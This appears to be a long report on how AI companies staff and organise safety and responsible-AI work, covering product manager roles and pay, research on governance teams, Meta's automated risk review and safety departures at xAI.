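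The platform team wants releases to move quickly, so risk specialists from the second line should agree to the threshold the product manager proposes and to any later change that loosens it. Otherwise a small software update could weaken a company policy without anyone in the governance function knowing.

### Skills and pay

The job requires knowledge of machine learning, product management and risk, and employers often accept less of one to get enough of the others. Microsoft's *Principal Product Manager- Responsible AI* (2026) plans tools for evaluations, red teaming, safety guardrails and monitoring, but the role requires eight years as a product manager for business software or a comparable role at a start-up. Google DeepMind's *Product Manager, Responsibility* must understand AI safety deeply but need not be a machine learning specialist. Microsoft AI's model security post instead requires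 practical experience of machine learning and attacks on language models, but is open to people from software or security engineering.

Microsoft's *Principal Product Manager* (2025) lists the widest range of qualifications. The manager turns the EU AI Act, the American government's voluntary AI risk framework and an international standard for managing AI into product features, such as limits on what an agent may do. Ideally, candidates know these rules, understand how agents fail, have the technical knowledge to work with engineers, and have at least ten years' experience in product management or applied AI.

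Few people have this mix of skills because each is learned in a different job. Product managers learn to choose between features that different users want. Machine learning engineers learn why a good test score can be misleading. People in audit or compliance learn what evidence a control needs and how colleagues get around controls. Also, generative AI only became a mass-market product in late 2022, so nobody has ten years' experience of running one.

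Safety teams also compete for staff with teams that build ordinary AI products. Fortune (2025) reported on a Netflix vacancy for a manager of internal generative AI tools, which required at least six years of product management experience and an understanding of model training, fine-tuning and evaluation metrics. Netflix's *Product Manager* (2025), a listing for a role on data tools for the machine learning platform, requires ten years' experience and gives a maximum pay of $725,000. To hire someone with this background, a safeguards team has to offer something other than higher pay, or accept a less experienced candidate.

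| Post | Experience sought | Advertised annual pay |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Safety Measurement | 6+ years | $293,000–$385,000 |
| OpenAI, Sensitive Deployments | Record of shipping complex products | $347,000–$385,000 |
| OpenAI, Program Manager, Safety | Graduate degree or equivalent experience | $162,000–$240,000 |
| Anthropic, Safeguards | 5+ years | $305,000–$385,000 |
| Microsoft AI, AI Model Security | 5+ years | $139,900–$274,800 |
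| Microsoft, Responsible AI | 8+ years | $142,800–$274,800 |
| Google DeepMind, Responsibility | Experience managing product managers | $183,000–$271,000 |
| Netflix, data tools | 10+ years | $240,000–$725,000 |

These figures are only roughly comparable because OpenAI and Anthropic also offer shares, Google DeepMind adds a bonus, and Microsoft pays more in San Francisco and New York. But the difference within OpenAI is large. The person who coordinates its launch safety reviews earns at most $240,000, less than the minimum for either of its safety product managers.

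### What product managers say about responsibility

Smith, Luka and their colleagues, most of them at the University of California, Berkeley, studied how people in product jobs deal with the risks of generative AI. They interviewed 25 product managers in the United States, mainly at technology companies, and surveyed 303 people in several countries. Only 49% of the survey respondents described themselves as product managers, and many of the others worked in marketing, design or engineering. Google funded the research.

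About 77% of respondents said that they or their teams were unclear about what responsible use looked like, 46% reported a lack of resources or tools, and 37% reported a lack of incentives. The 77% figure is probably not exact, because 27% ticked "none" when asked about challenges, and some people must have ticked both for the two shares to add up to 104%.

In a summary of the survey for the World Economic Forum, *The playbook for responsible generative AI development and use*, Genevieve Smith (2025) reports that only 19% of respondents had incentives for responsible use. Since just 37% listed a lack of incentives as a challenge, more than four in ten reported having no incentives but did not list this as a challenge. They may have thought the work was someone else's job.

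The interviews partly support that explanation. One product manager assumed that colleagues had approved a tool before it reached the team. Earlier researchers had described product managers as gatekeepers, because engineers and ethicists had to persuade them before anything changed. The managers Smith and colleagues interviewed mostly saw themselves as guardrails, people who uphold standards that senior leaders have set. If engineers leave a decision to the product manager, and the product manager leaves it to an executive who never hears of it, nobody makes the decision. A review gate with a named approver could prevent this, at least for the risks it tests.

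The survey also suggests that a platform could help with testing. About 47% of respondents took steps to protect data privacy, but only 30% tested for bias and 14% did red teaming or other adversarial testing. Smith and colleagues attribute the difference largely to resources. A product manager can read a model's documentation alone, but adversarial testing usually needs specialists, tools and management approval. If the platform ran a basic adversarial test on every new model, even product managers with no budget for testing would have the results.

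Company policy seemed to matter too. After allowing for company size and industry, the odds of adversarial testing were about 14 times as high where the company had a generative AI policy. The difference in how common testing was would be smaller than that. If 5% of people without a policy did it, the same odds ratio would imply a little over 40% of those with one. That is still a big difference, but companies that already test their models may be more likely to write policies. Respondents reported their own behaviour, so some of the testing may have been less thorough than it sounds.

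### Targets for speed

The interviewees' main complaint about incentives was that, as one put it, "promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff". A product manager's results reflect a delayed launch but usually not a harm that a check prevented.

On a platform the pressure is less direct. Prime Video, Amazon's streaming service, wants its platform product manager to help teams move "from idea to production faster" by removing bottlenecks. A release gate is a bottleneck, and speeding it up is often good for safety because teams are more likely to work around a slow gate. But shortening the tests and loosening the thresholds also speed it up, and doing so is often easier than improving the software.

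Adoption is a safer target for product managers if the platform's checks are compulsory, because each team that joins becomes subject to them. Pursuing adoption can still distort priorities. Microsoft sells its responsible AI tools as well as using them, so it may put a feature that attracts customers ahead of one that its own reviewers need.

The security product manager at Microsoft AI must limit how much the company's models can help attackers write malware, while also making the models better at finding weaknesses for security staff. These goals conflict because writing malware and finding weaknesses draw on much of the same technical ability. The manager is also responsible for the security part of each decision to launch or hold a model, which is a good reason to have someone outside the team check the result. Anthropic expects its cyber safeguards manager to distinguish a first workable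 version from the ideal one. This is normal product work, but a feature missing from a safeguard can give attackers an opening.

A company can reduce this pressure by judging the product manager on errors as well as speed. It might track how long low-risk releases wait and how many serious problems turn up in releases that passed the gate. Smith suggests that managers record small responsible actions and mention them in performance reviews. This takes little effort, but the credit probably won't outweigh a missed launch unless senior leaders change what they reward.

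### Whether product skill makes safety work more useful

Some people who build AI tools argue that safety work needs good product managers as well as researchers. A method that shows how a model reached its answer, for instance, does little good until someone builds it into a tool that people want to use. The product manager then has to decide how much to show, since a short answer saves the user time but a fuller one makes errors easier to notice. Few people will use a tool that is too much like a research project, but if the product manager always puts convenience first, the tool may be no safer than its competitors.

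*Making the Right Thing* (2025) gives some support for involving product people early. Jung, Saxena and colleagues note that fixing ethical problems after a company has trained and deployed a model is often impractical. They designed an exercise in which professionals compare several product ideas at once, weighing ethical risks alongside cost, technical feasibility and likely demand. They wanted a team to be able to compare 10 to 20 ideas within two hours. Participants were willing to consider ethical risks at this stage and could identify ideas with low risk and high benefit.

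Release gates act after most of the work is finished, so it is useful to consider risks earlier. A platform product manager could ask for a short registry entry when a team proposes a model, before the team spends months on training. But the participants also said they did not often brainstorm new products, so people elsewhere in the company may choose the ideas. And willingness to discuss risk in an exercise is weak evidence that a company will later drop a profitable idea.

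The main objection to the broader argument is that product skill cannot make up for a bad safety method. A product manager can get a thousand teams to use a test, but if the test misses the important failures, those teams will have false confidence. Product managers add most when researchers already have a method that works but few people use it. When nobody knows how to measure the risk, another researcher may be the better hire.

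No published study compares the safety records of companies with and without these product managers. A company could run a smaller test fairly easily on its own platform. The manager could turn on a new gate for a random half of the teams and for the rest three months later, then compare the two groups' serious incidents, delays and attempts to avoid the platform. Serious incidents may be too rare to show a difference in one company, but delays and workarounds would show up quickly.

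## What studies found when governance staff tried to change other teams

A release gate works only if product teams answer the review questions truthfully and fix problems found in testing. Governance staff therefore also use training, templates, coaching and local representatives to try to change how other teams work. Researchers have described the difficulties well but have rarely tested ways to overcome them.

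### The review of 161 studies

Deng and colleagues looked for peer-reviewed studies of people who work on AI in companies, published up to August 2025. Of the 161 they found, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 participants. Surveys were used in 28 and workshops in 26. Only three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers watch and question people as they work, and two ran controlled experiments. The review is therefore good evidence of what practitioners say about their work but weak evidence of whether any method changes a product.

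The review's nine authors had all published studies of the kind they were reviewing, so they know the field well. But five of them work at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft has a large responsible AI programme. That is a reason to be more cautious about the review's positive findings than about its criticisms, which are severe.

Responsible AI work has shifted from volunteers to designated staff. In studies from before 2023, practitioners often found bias by chance, discussed it informally, or tested for it only after a public complaint. In later studies, more practitioners described regular fairness tests. Some of this change may come from who took part. Once companies create responsible AI posts, researchers can recruit the people who hold them, and those people are likely to describe an organised process. In one study in the review, Vaast partly avoided this problem by interviewing the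 same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They thought people in their field had come to take AI ethics more seriously, though this is evidence about attitudes and not about products.

Training has been inadequate, and more than 120 of the papers reported that practitioners, including people whose job was responsible AI, lacked expertise. Some tried to make a model fair by deleting the data on people's sex, which often fails because other data, such as job history, can reveal it. Others ran all the fairness measures in a toolkit without understanding them, then used the results to justify the model.

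More than 120 papers described weak employer support for responsible AI staff. These staff often had to work within a schedule and budget set by the product team, which left time only for superficial tests. Some companies had review boards with members from several departments, but these were rare and often had no clear authority over development. The count of papers measures how often researchers mentioned the problem, so it can't be used to estimate what share of companies have it.

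Most of the studies also predate the widespread use of generative AI at work or do not focus on it. Deng and colleagues call for research inside OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, where work is faster and the stakes may be higher. Without that research, applying the existing findings to those companies is partly guesswork.

### A governance team that most colleagues ignored

Interviews depend on what people remember and are willing to say. Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, also watched people at work in an unnamed technology organisation that wanted all its teams to adopt responsible AI (RAI) practices. During 2023 they sat in on three meetings of its governance team, eight project meetings, and four sessions in which a governance team member worked with a data scientist. They interviewed five employees as well. The organisation did not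 let them record anything, so they relied on notes from about 22 hours of observation.

The governance team did most of what experts usually recommend. It wrote templates with step-by-step instructions, set up workflows and produced training modules based on academic and industry practice. Its members coached data scientists, checked on their progress, answered questions and brought in outside researchers.

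The project teams mostly ignored the governance staff's efforts. One data scientist skipped the template's sections on fairness and validation and filled in only the part on data sources, which she needed for her own task. In the project meetings that governance staff attended, responsible AI came up once, in passing. A developer said she would use the assessment template only if the organisation made it compulsory. Another team completed its templates after the work was done, to show clients that it had complied. When the researchers asked about possible concerns, one data scientist immediately said the project had none.

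Nahar and colleagues suspect that the data scientists had learned from news coverage to think of responsible AI as a matter of race and gender bias. If a project did not obviously involve either, they saw nothing to discuss and overlooked risks such as privacy violations. This is plausible, but a simpler explanation is that they had client deadlines and nobody required the extra work. Making the templates compulsory would probably have produced more completed templates, but it might not have produced much more thought, because data scientists did the minimum even when their own managers asked.

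The study covered only one organisation, and the researchers saw little of its daily work outside meetings. Still, the findings give companies a reason to doubt that training modules and templates are evidence of progress.

### Memorable stories as a remedy

Nahar and colleagues concluded that better templates would not help much if data scientists saw no reason to use them. They built software that uses a language model to write short fictional stories about harm the user's own project could cause. In one example, maintenance software starts delaying repairs to a building's accessible lift because few people use it. The lift then breaks down and traps the disabled employee who depends on it.

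The software first lists people the system could affect, including some the developers would probably overlook. It combines them with different types of harm, drafts a story for each combination, rewrites the predictable ones, and picks the two most severe. The researchers wanted the stories to be concrete and surprising enough to remember.

The researchers tested the method on 29 practitioners, who each looked for possible harms in a project of their own, using questions from Microsoft's impact assessment guide. Everyone did a first task without stories. For the second, the researchers randomly assigned them either the more memorable stories or ordinary ones that a language model had written from a simple prompt.

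| Average per person | Ordinary stories | Memorable stories |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes on first task (no stories) | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| Minutes on second task | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| Harms listed in second task | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| New categories of harm in second task | 0.3 | 1.4 |

Because the assignment was random and the differences are large, the memorable stories probably made people look harder for harms. The new categories of harm are better evidence of this than the extra minutes, some of which people spent reading. One participant asked for three more stories and spent 31 minutes on the task. Participants with ordinary stories often skimmed them, and one asked if it was okay to just copy a story into the form.

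The researchers did not measure whether the harms people listed were likely or important. Software that picks the most severe stories may draw attention away from common harms and toward dramatic ones. In a separate check of 240 stories, raters judged 89% of the memorable ones relevant to the product, compared with 98% of the ordinary ones.

Two months later, the researchers wrote to 25 of the participants, and nine replied. The six who had read memorable stories all described changes, such as recruiting a wider range of people for data collection or checking data more carefully before training. Of the three who had read ordinary stories, one had made no changes and the other two had only vague or future plans. This is limited evidence, because few people replied and those who had made changes were probably more likely to answer.

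The participants also came from LinkedIn, Twitter and a Slack group, not from the organisation whose data scientists had been indifferent. Five already cared about responsible AI, and the type of story made little difference to them. Only two were openly dismissive. One, who worked on code generation, listed no harms at first, but after reading the stories admitted that the system might work less well on code that was not in English. That is encouraging, but it happened in a paid one-hour session with a researcher present. A busy team that saw such stories before every launch might soon skim them too.

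### A workshop at a start-up

In *Engaged AI Governance*, Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026) asked developers to decide for themselves how to meet the requirements of the EU AI Act. Jarvers was the AI governance officer at a start-up that makes AI software for training and supporting industrial workers, and that had about ten people in development and related roles. Its products did not count as high-risk under the Act, but its leaders wanted to be ready in case that changed. Jarvers reduced the relevant parts of the law to 14 requirements, including keeping logs, telling users they are dealing with an AI, and managing risk.

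In November 2025, three AI engineers, four software developers and a product owner spent 90 minutes in a workshop on these requirements, during a strategy session that was already scheduled. Working in small groups, they wrote down what they already did about each requirement and what else they could do. They then placed the ideas on a chart of effort against impact. The researchers and the chief technology officer turned the results into a 12-month plan, and the tasks went into the software the developers used for their other work.

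The researchers followed three tasks for eight weeks. The largest was a logging system, which took two developers 32 hours in total. They had wanted one anyway, because customers' descriptions of errors were often incomplete. When the work ran into a technical problem on the first day, the chief technology officer allowed only one more day, because a longer delay would have threatened a customer deadline. The developers finished in time, but the logs identify only the customer organisation. For some high-risk systems, the Act requires logs to identify the person who checked the AI's output.

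The second task, checking whether users knew they were dealing with an AI, took two hours and showed that the chatbot already told them. The third, drawing diagrams of the system's structure, took about eight hours, and the developers thought the diagrams had negligible value beyond compliance.

This is a respectable result for 42 hours of work, and the study is unusual in following tasks after the workshop ended. But it had no comparison group, and a governance officer with the same support from leaders might have got the logging system built without a workshop. The start-up was also probably better prepared than most, because it already had certified systems for managing security and AI. Deng and colleagues found that start-ups usually struggle more than large companies to support responsible AI work.

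The evidence on attitudes is weaker. One participant wrote that governance now seemed "less like a necessary evil", and another was surprised by how much the law had in common with the team's own interests. But the survey asked for names, and the colleague who would read the answers was in charge of governance. Even so, seven of the eight agreed afterwards that governance competes with product quality for time and resources.

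The developers' ranking of the requirements is a bigger problem for this approach. They gave high marks to work that helped users or themselves, but rated formal risk management, data governance and technical documentation as high effort and low impact. Outsiders need documents like these to check what a company has done, and a team with a serious problem may have the least interest in writing them. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos accept that outside checks are necessary. Their results suggest that developers should have a large say in how to meet a requirement, but not in whether to meet it.

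Any of three differences could explain why this effort succeeded and the one Nahar and colleagues observed failed. The start-up was much smaller, its developers helped write the plan, and its leaders gave them paid time to carry it out. Two cases are not enough to show which difference mattered. Paid time seems especially important, because without it even a developer who agrees with the governance team has to take time from other work.

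### Incentives and personal risk

In older interviews, some staff described doing responsible AI work without time or authority from their employers. For *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020) interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations, mostly in the United States. Eleven did responsible AI work as volunteers, on top of their official jobs, and 14 worked on it alone. Some volunteers did not know how to present the work in their performance reviews. In several cases, the employer created a full-time team only after volunteers, some of whom put their careers at risk, had investigated possible bias in a model being prepared for release.

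Without authority, staff had to find arguments managers would accept. Some of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed asked in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out about a problem. In the studies Deng and colleagues reviewed, practitioners also appealed to regulation, customer demand and long-term profit. Several of those studies warn that a company persuaded only by profit may settle for whatever improves its image.

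More of this work was official by 2023, when Ali, Christin and colleagues published *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, but many of the people doing it still could not require other teams to make changes. Most of the 25 people they interviewed worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. Colleagues were usually friendly and often agreed with them in principle, but product managers controlled the time and money and resisted anything that might delay a launch. This fits what product managers told Smith and colleagues about promotions.

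One woman, whom the researchers call Kate, rarely mentioned fairness or ethics to product teams and instead offered to help them make a better product. This is a good tactic when the harm is also a defect, such as a speech recogniser that fails on some accents, but it is less useful when the harmful feature is popular. An intern at a company that depended on user engagement had to look for proof that leaving harmful activity alone would cost the company more money than slowing it down, and he never saw evidence that strong.

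The same intern had three bosses in three months. Reorganisations are especially damaging to staff who rely on persuasion, because those staff lose the colleagues who had learned to trust them. A reviewer with formal authority would still have it, at least officially.

Some interviewees felt the work endangered their careers. One, whom the researchers call Dave, had started the AI ethics work at his previous company. He left because he would have to be the one to raise the alarm if a serious problem appeared around the time of a launch, and he had no protection if he did. He also thought people in such jobs were often too junior for that responsibility. Another interviewee said that calling loudly for more caution was risky, because objecting was not part of the normal process and meant appealing to senior leaders.

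Many interviewees said that speaking up was riskier for people from marginalised groups. These people often cared most about the work, sometimes because they had experienced discrimination themselves, and so felt more obliged to speak up. Interviewees repeatedly mentioned Gebru's departure from Google as a warning.

These accounts show that the fear is real and has driven at least one capable person out of a job, but not how often companies punish people who object. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many refused to take part, some because of non-disclosure agreements. If those who refused had more to lose, the interviews understate the problem. But unhappy staff may also be keener to talk to researchers, in which case the interviews would exaggerate it. Either way, a company that relies on staff being brave enough to object will hear fewer objections than its employees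 have.

### Which methods have evidence

The evidence for training is mixed. In several surveys that Deng and colleagues reviewed, practitioners named lack of knowledge as their main obstacle. One study found that fairness testing had become a habit for some developers, especially where employers helped them learn the tools, though those employers may already have cared more about fairness. At the organisation Nahar and colleagues observed, training had little visible effect. Training is most likely to help people who want to do the work but misread their tools. Deng and colleagues recommend separate training for engineers, product managers, designers and policy staff. This is sensible because an engineer may need to learn what a rule is for, while a policy specialist may need to learn what a test can show, but no trial has compared separate training with general training.

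Templates can help, despite what Nahar and colleagues saw, because staff in some of the reviewed studies adapted checklists to their own work and found them useful. Of the additions described here, only the memorable stories have support from a randomised experiment, and it measured people's effort in one session, not the safety of what they built.

Local representatives are popular, and Microsoft's champions are a large example, but none of these studies compares teams that have a representative with teams that don't. The closest evidence comes from the start-up, where the governance officer knew the developers and worked beside them. Interviews at other companies also suggest that people learn responsible AI from mentors and peers. However, a representative may end up doing everyone else's share of the work. Ali and colleagues found that some product teams tried to hand all ethics work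 to the ethics staff, even when only the product team understood the model. A representative in that position needs a manager who will support them when they refuse such work.

Interviews offer some support for performance targets. A few recent studies found that documentation targets at some companies help staff keep at this tedious work. Dave had once heard that persuading the chief executive to adopt an ethics measure as one of the company's main targets would change everything. That may well be true, but someone would have to choose the measure. Engineers who tried fairness tools asked ethics staff whether the passing score was 80% or 85%, and often there was no good answer. A target for the number of completed assessments would be easy to set, but it would reward the kind of form-filling that Nahar and colleagues saw.

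Escalation routes, which let staff take a dispute to someone more senior, have the least direct evidence. Deng and colleagues recommend them, and participants in a workshop that Rakova and colleagues held at a machine learning conference proposed that people at several levels of a company should be able to veto a product. No study here tests either idea. Ali and colleagues cite a survey of algorithm auditors in which 80% said they had made recommendations nobody carried out. A veto would make such advice harder to ignore, but it could also give product teams a reason to consult the reviewer as late as possible.

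## Meta and xAI: fewer people and automated review

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, has automated much of its risk review and cut the staff who used to do it by hand. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of the Grok chatbot, lost several people who led its safety work around the time it became part of SpaceX in February 2026. Neither company appears to publish a count of its safety staff, so outsiders rely mostly on leaked documents, memos and former employees.

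### Meta's Responsible AI team

Meta formed a Responsible AI team in 2019 to look for problems in its AI, such as models trained on too narrow a range of data, according to Startup Daily's *Not responsible*. A related group for responsible innovation closed in 2022. Meta laid off some of the Responsible AI team in 2023, according to TechTarget's *Possible reasons for Meta disbanding its responsible AI team*, and split up the rest that November.

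Most of the remaining members went to the group that builds generative AI products, and others to AI infrastructure. Meta told Reuters that it wanted to "bring the staff closer to the development of core products and technologies". ITPro's *Meta ditching its responsible AI team doesn't bode well* partly accepts this reason. In IBTimes UK's *Meta Splits Up Its Responsible AI Team*, Meta spokesperson Jon Carvill promises that the former members will keep supporting responsible AI work across the company.

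In effect, Meta replaced a central team with embedded staff. Google gave much the same reason when it moved its responsible AI researchers into DeepMind a few months later. Someone who moves to an infrastructure team may do no responsible AI work after a few months, and it is unclear how many of the former members still do any.

### How the automated review works

For years, a Meta product team could not release a feature to billions of users until human reviewers had checked it for risks such as privacy violations and harm to children. In *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy*, Allyn and Bond (2025) reported for the American broadcaster NPR that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these reviews. The change, described in internal documents they had seen, spread through the company in April and May 2025.

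The product team fills in a questionnaire about its project. In most cases, software then returns an "instant decision" that lists the risks it has found and the requirements the team must meet. The team makes any changes, confirms that it has met the requirements, and launches. People still review some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk or where the team wants advice, but human review is no longer the default.

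Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, objected to NPR's account. "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta," he said in a discussion summarised in *Meta's risk assessment updates look toward holistic approach*, from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy staff. Sherman said that people write down in advance the decisions they used to make case by case, and software applies them. In his example, the software could check a new product against a set of rules on deleting data before a person gave it a final review. People handle problems that the software flags and areas that the rules do not cover.

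The two accounts are closer than Sherman suggested. He confirmed the questionnaire and the instant decision, and he said the process would start with privacy, AI governance, youth protection, and safety and security. Those areas overlap with the sensitive ones that worried NPR's sources. If people write one rule and software applies it to 500 features, people have decided on the rule but may not have looked at any of the features.

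A more important difference is who sends a case to a human reviewer. In the documents that Allyn and Bond saw, the product team decides, while in Sherman's account the system also refers cases automatically. Suppose a team gives a chatbot a realistic voice. A question about whether the app stores recordings would bring up the rules on deleting data. But if no question covers whether lonely teenagers might talk to the voice for hours, the software has nothing to flag, and the team may not think to request a review.

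Meta told NPR that it automates only low-risk decisions and audits the automated ones. Its European headquarters in Ireland keeps control of decisions about products and user data in the European Union, so decisions affecting users there may get more human scrutiny than those affecting people elsewhere.

The system had grown by March 2026. *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (Protti, 2026) describes a single programme that covers privacy, safety and security across the company and handles tens of thousands of reviews a year. Michel Protti, Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for products, writes that software now fills in much of the paperwork, scans proposals for problems while engineers are still writing code, suggests fixes, and tracks changes in hundreds of data protection laws.

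Protti also writes that in most cases AI does a first pass and experts double-check its accuracy. This sounds like more human checking than NPR's documents described, but he does not say whether the experts check every case or only a sample. Sherman's objection to NPR's report is a good one if they check every case before launch, but if they check a few each month, most features still launch without a specialist's review. Protti calls the results clear but gives no error rates.

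### Cuts in Meta's risk organisation

In October 2025, Protti told staff that Meta would cut jobs in its risk organisation because it was replacing individual manual reviews with "a more consistent and automated process". The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025) cites a New York Times figure of more than 100 job cuts. Some of those people may have stayed at Meta, since CPO Magazine's *Meta Announces New Layoff of Privacy Compliance Employees* says that at least 100 staff either lost their jobs or moved to different ones. Software would review low-risk product updates, and people would audit the results later. People would still review anything with a high or novel risk.

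Meta cut jobs among product risk programme managers, in a shared services group, and in the Global Security and Privacy team. It merged what remained of that team with the data protection officer's team and another group, under the name Regulatory Compliance Programs. In a memo quoted in Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*, Protti wrote that because of better automation, "we don't need as many roles". Other reports suggested that executives were also frustrated with reviewers who slowed down product development. Both could be true, because replacing reviewers with software also removes people who could object.

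Meta has not disclosed how large the organisation was, so it is unclear how severe the cut was. Losing 100 people would cripple a group of 200 but would be a modest change in a group of 2,000. Meta cannot close the organisation altogether, because a 2019 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, requires certain posts and practices until 2039. The settlement, which also included a $5 billion fine, is mainly about privacy, so it probably protects privacy reviewers better than people who look for other harms.

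Later cuts are harder to connect to risk work because none of the reported figures is specific to risk staff. OPB's *Meta will lay off 10% of its staff* (2026) reports that Meta announced the layoffs in April 2026. The company also considered shrinking some teams by up to 60% and giving the work to AI. *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* (Stan, 2026) reports that Meta cancelled a second wave of layoffs when its AI agents did less than it had hoped. Klaric (2026), in *The Pulse*, writes that the episode left Meta with low morale. The cancelled wave is a reason to be careful with any company's forecast of how many jobs its software can do.

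### Who decides about Meta's most capable models

A different group handles frontier safety at Meta. Specialists in Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division that trains the company's main models, test for dangerous capabilities and write the safety reports. A Preparedness, Red Teaming and Alignment team and an AI Security team signed both the *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) and the report on the model's next version.

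Meta has fewer people reviewing ordinary product changes, but it has added at least some people to work on the security of models and agents. In June 2026 it hired three founders of Virtue AI, a start-up that makes security tools for AI, along with other members of their team, according to Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026).

In April 2026, Meta announced a new version of its frontier safety framework, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (Meta, 2026), which covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control. The main decision-makers are the Chief AI Officer, Alexandr Wang, and a Director of Alignment and Risk, who works under him. The director runs the risk assessments, the safeguards and the published reports. Wang must make sure that the director has enough staff, money and computing power to do this well.

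Before a release, evaluators test the model without its safeguards, and Wang and the director use the results to rate its risk as critical, high, or moderate or lower. That rating determines which precautions the model needs. Once the precautions are in place, staff assess the remaining risk, and Wang or the director can ask for more tests, require more safeguards, or approve the release.

The framework is not entirely clear about who makes the final decision. One passage allows either Wang or the director to approve a model, while a later one requires Wang's approval. The second reading seems more likely, since Wang supervises the director. A director who wanted to block a release could refuse to recommend it, but apparently could not overrule Wang, who also runs the division that built the model. Google DeepMind has much the same conflict, since the executive in charge of delivering Gemini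 also heads the lab.

Some checks come from outside the division. New launches across Meta must go through the company's risk review. An internal governance function periodically examines how teams manage risk, and the board oversees compliance with product rules and the law. Meta is also developing a way for staff to report breaches of the framework confidentially or anonymously, with protection against retaliation. But the reports would go to Wang and the director as well as the governance function, so if an employee complained that Wang had approved a dangerous model, Wang would receive the complaint.

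According to Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), the model reached the high level before staff added safeguards, although its capabilities for escaping control stayed at moderate or lower. The teams built and tested several layers of protection and judged the remaining risk to be moderate or lower in every area, and Meta released the model in July. This shows that staff can record an unwelcome result under the framework and that they then had to add safeguards. It is weaker evidence that they could stop a release, because the report does not show whether Wang or anyone else considered holding the model back.

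### xAI before and after the merger

There seems to be no reliable public figure for the size of xAI's safety staff, and most of what is known concerns people who have left. Jimmy Ba, a co-founder who led research and safety, announced his departure in February 2026, a day after another co-founder, Tony Wu, according to Fortune's *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026). Field (2026) reported in The Verge's *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?* that only six of the twelve founders then remained. By then xAI had also lost its head of product safety and Norman Mu, who had led a safety team.

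At least 11 engineers announced in the same week that they were leaving, but that number covers every kind of job, so it does not show how many safety staff left. The "hundreds" of people who train Grok in subjects such as finance and science are no basis for an estimate either. They influence the chatbot's answers, but their job is not to decide whether a version is safe to release.

The strongest claims about safety come from two former employees who spoke to The Verge. The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* reports that one called safety "a dead org at xAI" and the other said, "There is zero safety whatsoever in the company." The second also said that Musk saw safety measures as censorship and pushed to make the model less restricted. AIChief's *Unpacking xAI's mass exodus* repeats a claim that xAI had dissolved its safety team, leaving very little review.

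These statements agree, but both sources were anonymous, and at least one had left before the February departures, as Ha (2026) pointed out in *Is safety is 'dead' at xAI?*. "Zero safety" is also hard to reconcile with the earlier record. In his farewell message, Mu credited his team with xAI's first risk management framework, its first model cards (public summaries of a model's tests and limits) and several rounds of safety training. A more cautious reading is that xAI once had a working safety team, that its leaders had gone by mid-February, and that some former colleagues believed little was left.

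Musk gave a different explanation for the departures, saying that xAI had reorganised to "improve speed of execution" and had to part with some people as a result. He told staff that "What matters is velocity and acceleration", according to Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI's Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026). He divided the company into four areas: the Grok chatbot and its voice product, coding, image and video generation, and a project called Macrohard to run a software company with AI agents. None of the four is a safety division, though safety engineers could work inside the Grok team, as embedded staff do elsewhere.

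An early draft of xAI's framework, from February 2025, proposed a "risk owner" for each main danger, such as cyberattacks or loss of control. This can work with very few people and no large central team, but if an owner leaves and is not replaced, no one is responsible for that risk.

Devin Kim, an engineer who left xAI in September 2025, before the merger, alleges in a lawsuit that the company fired him for raising safety concerns, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). Kim, who now heads an AI safety think tank, had worried that Grok might encourage discrimination and spread information about weapons of mass destruction. Neither xAI nor SpaceX had commented when the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技 covered the case in *SpaceX上市前被起诉* (2026). The complaint gives only Kim's side, but if it is accurate, xAI lost one of its internal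 critics months before the better-known departures.

Since the merger, SpaceX managers have taken over some of xAI's work. Jack Garabedian, an engineer from SpaceX's Starlink satellite business, replaced Diego Pasini as head of the group that trains Grok, according to Daily Tribune's *xAI shakes up Grok leadership* (2026). No news reports have identified who took over safety work from Ba or Mu, but SpaceX has since promised the White House to form an internal safety team by the end of 2026.

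### Whether a small staff can be enough

The best argument for automation is the volume of reviews. If Meta does 20,000 reviews a year and software handles 90% of them, about 2,000 remain for people, which is close to the number of generative AI reviews Microsoft completes. Specialists who no longer copy information between forms should have more time for those cases. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for ten years, told Allyn and Bond that a company needs more AI if it wants both speed and quality, as long as people check the system.

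Written rules should also make reviews more consistent. Without a rule, two tired reviewers may disagree about how long an app can keep location data. Leaving responsibility with the people who build a product has some merit too, since a team that must confirm it has met each requirement cannot easily hand all its ethics work to specialists.

But product teams have little reason to look hard for problems. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that Meta does not mainly judge them on privacy. He said some earlier self-assessments had turned into "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". He thought the quality of reviews would suffer if Meta automated too much, though he did not oppose automation altogether.

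Consistency is also less valuable when the rule is wrong. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, argues in *Does Meta Care About User Safety?* that reviewers need to understand who will use a product and in what circumstances, as well as how it works. It notes that Meta changed its chatbot rules only after journalists reported that the chatbots had held sexual conversations with minors. Software that applied the old rules perfectly would have approved the same chatbots. A human reviewer might have approved them too, but could have noticed that the rule made no sense.

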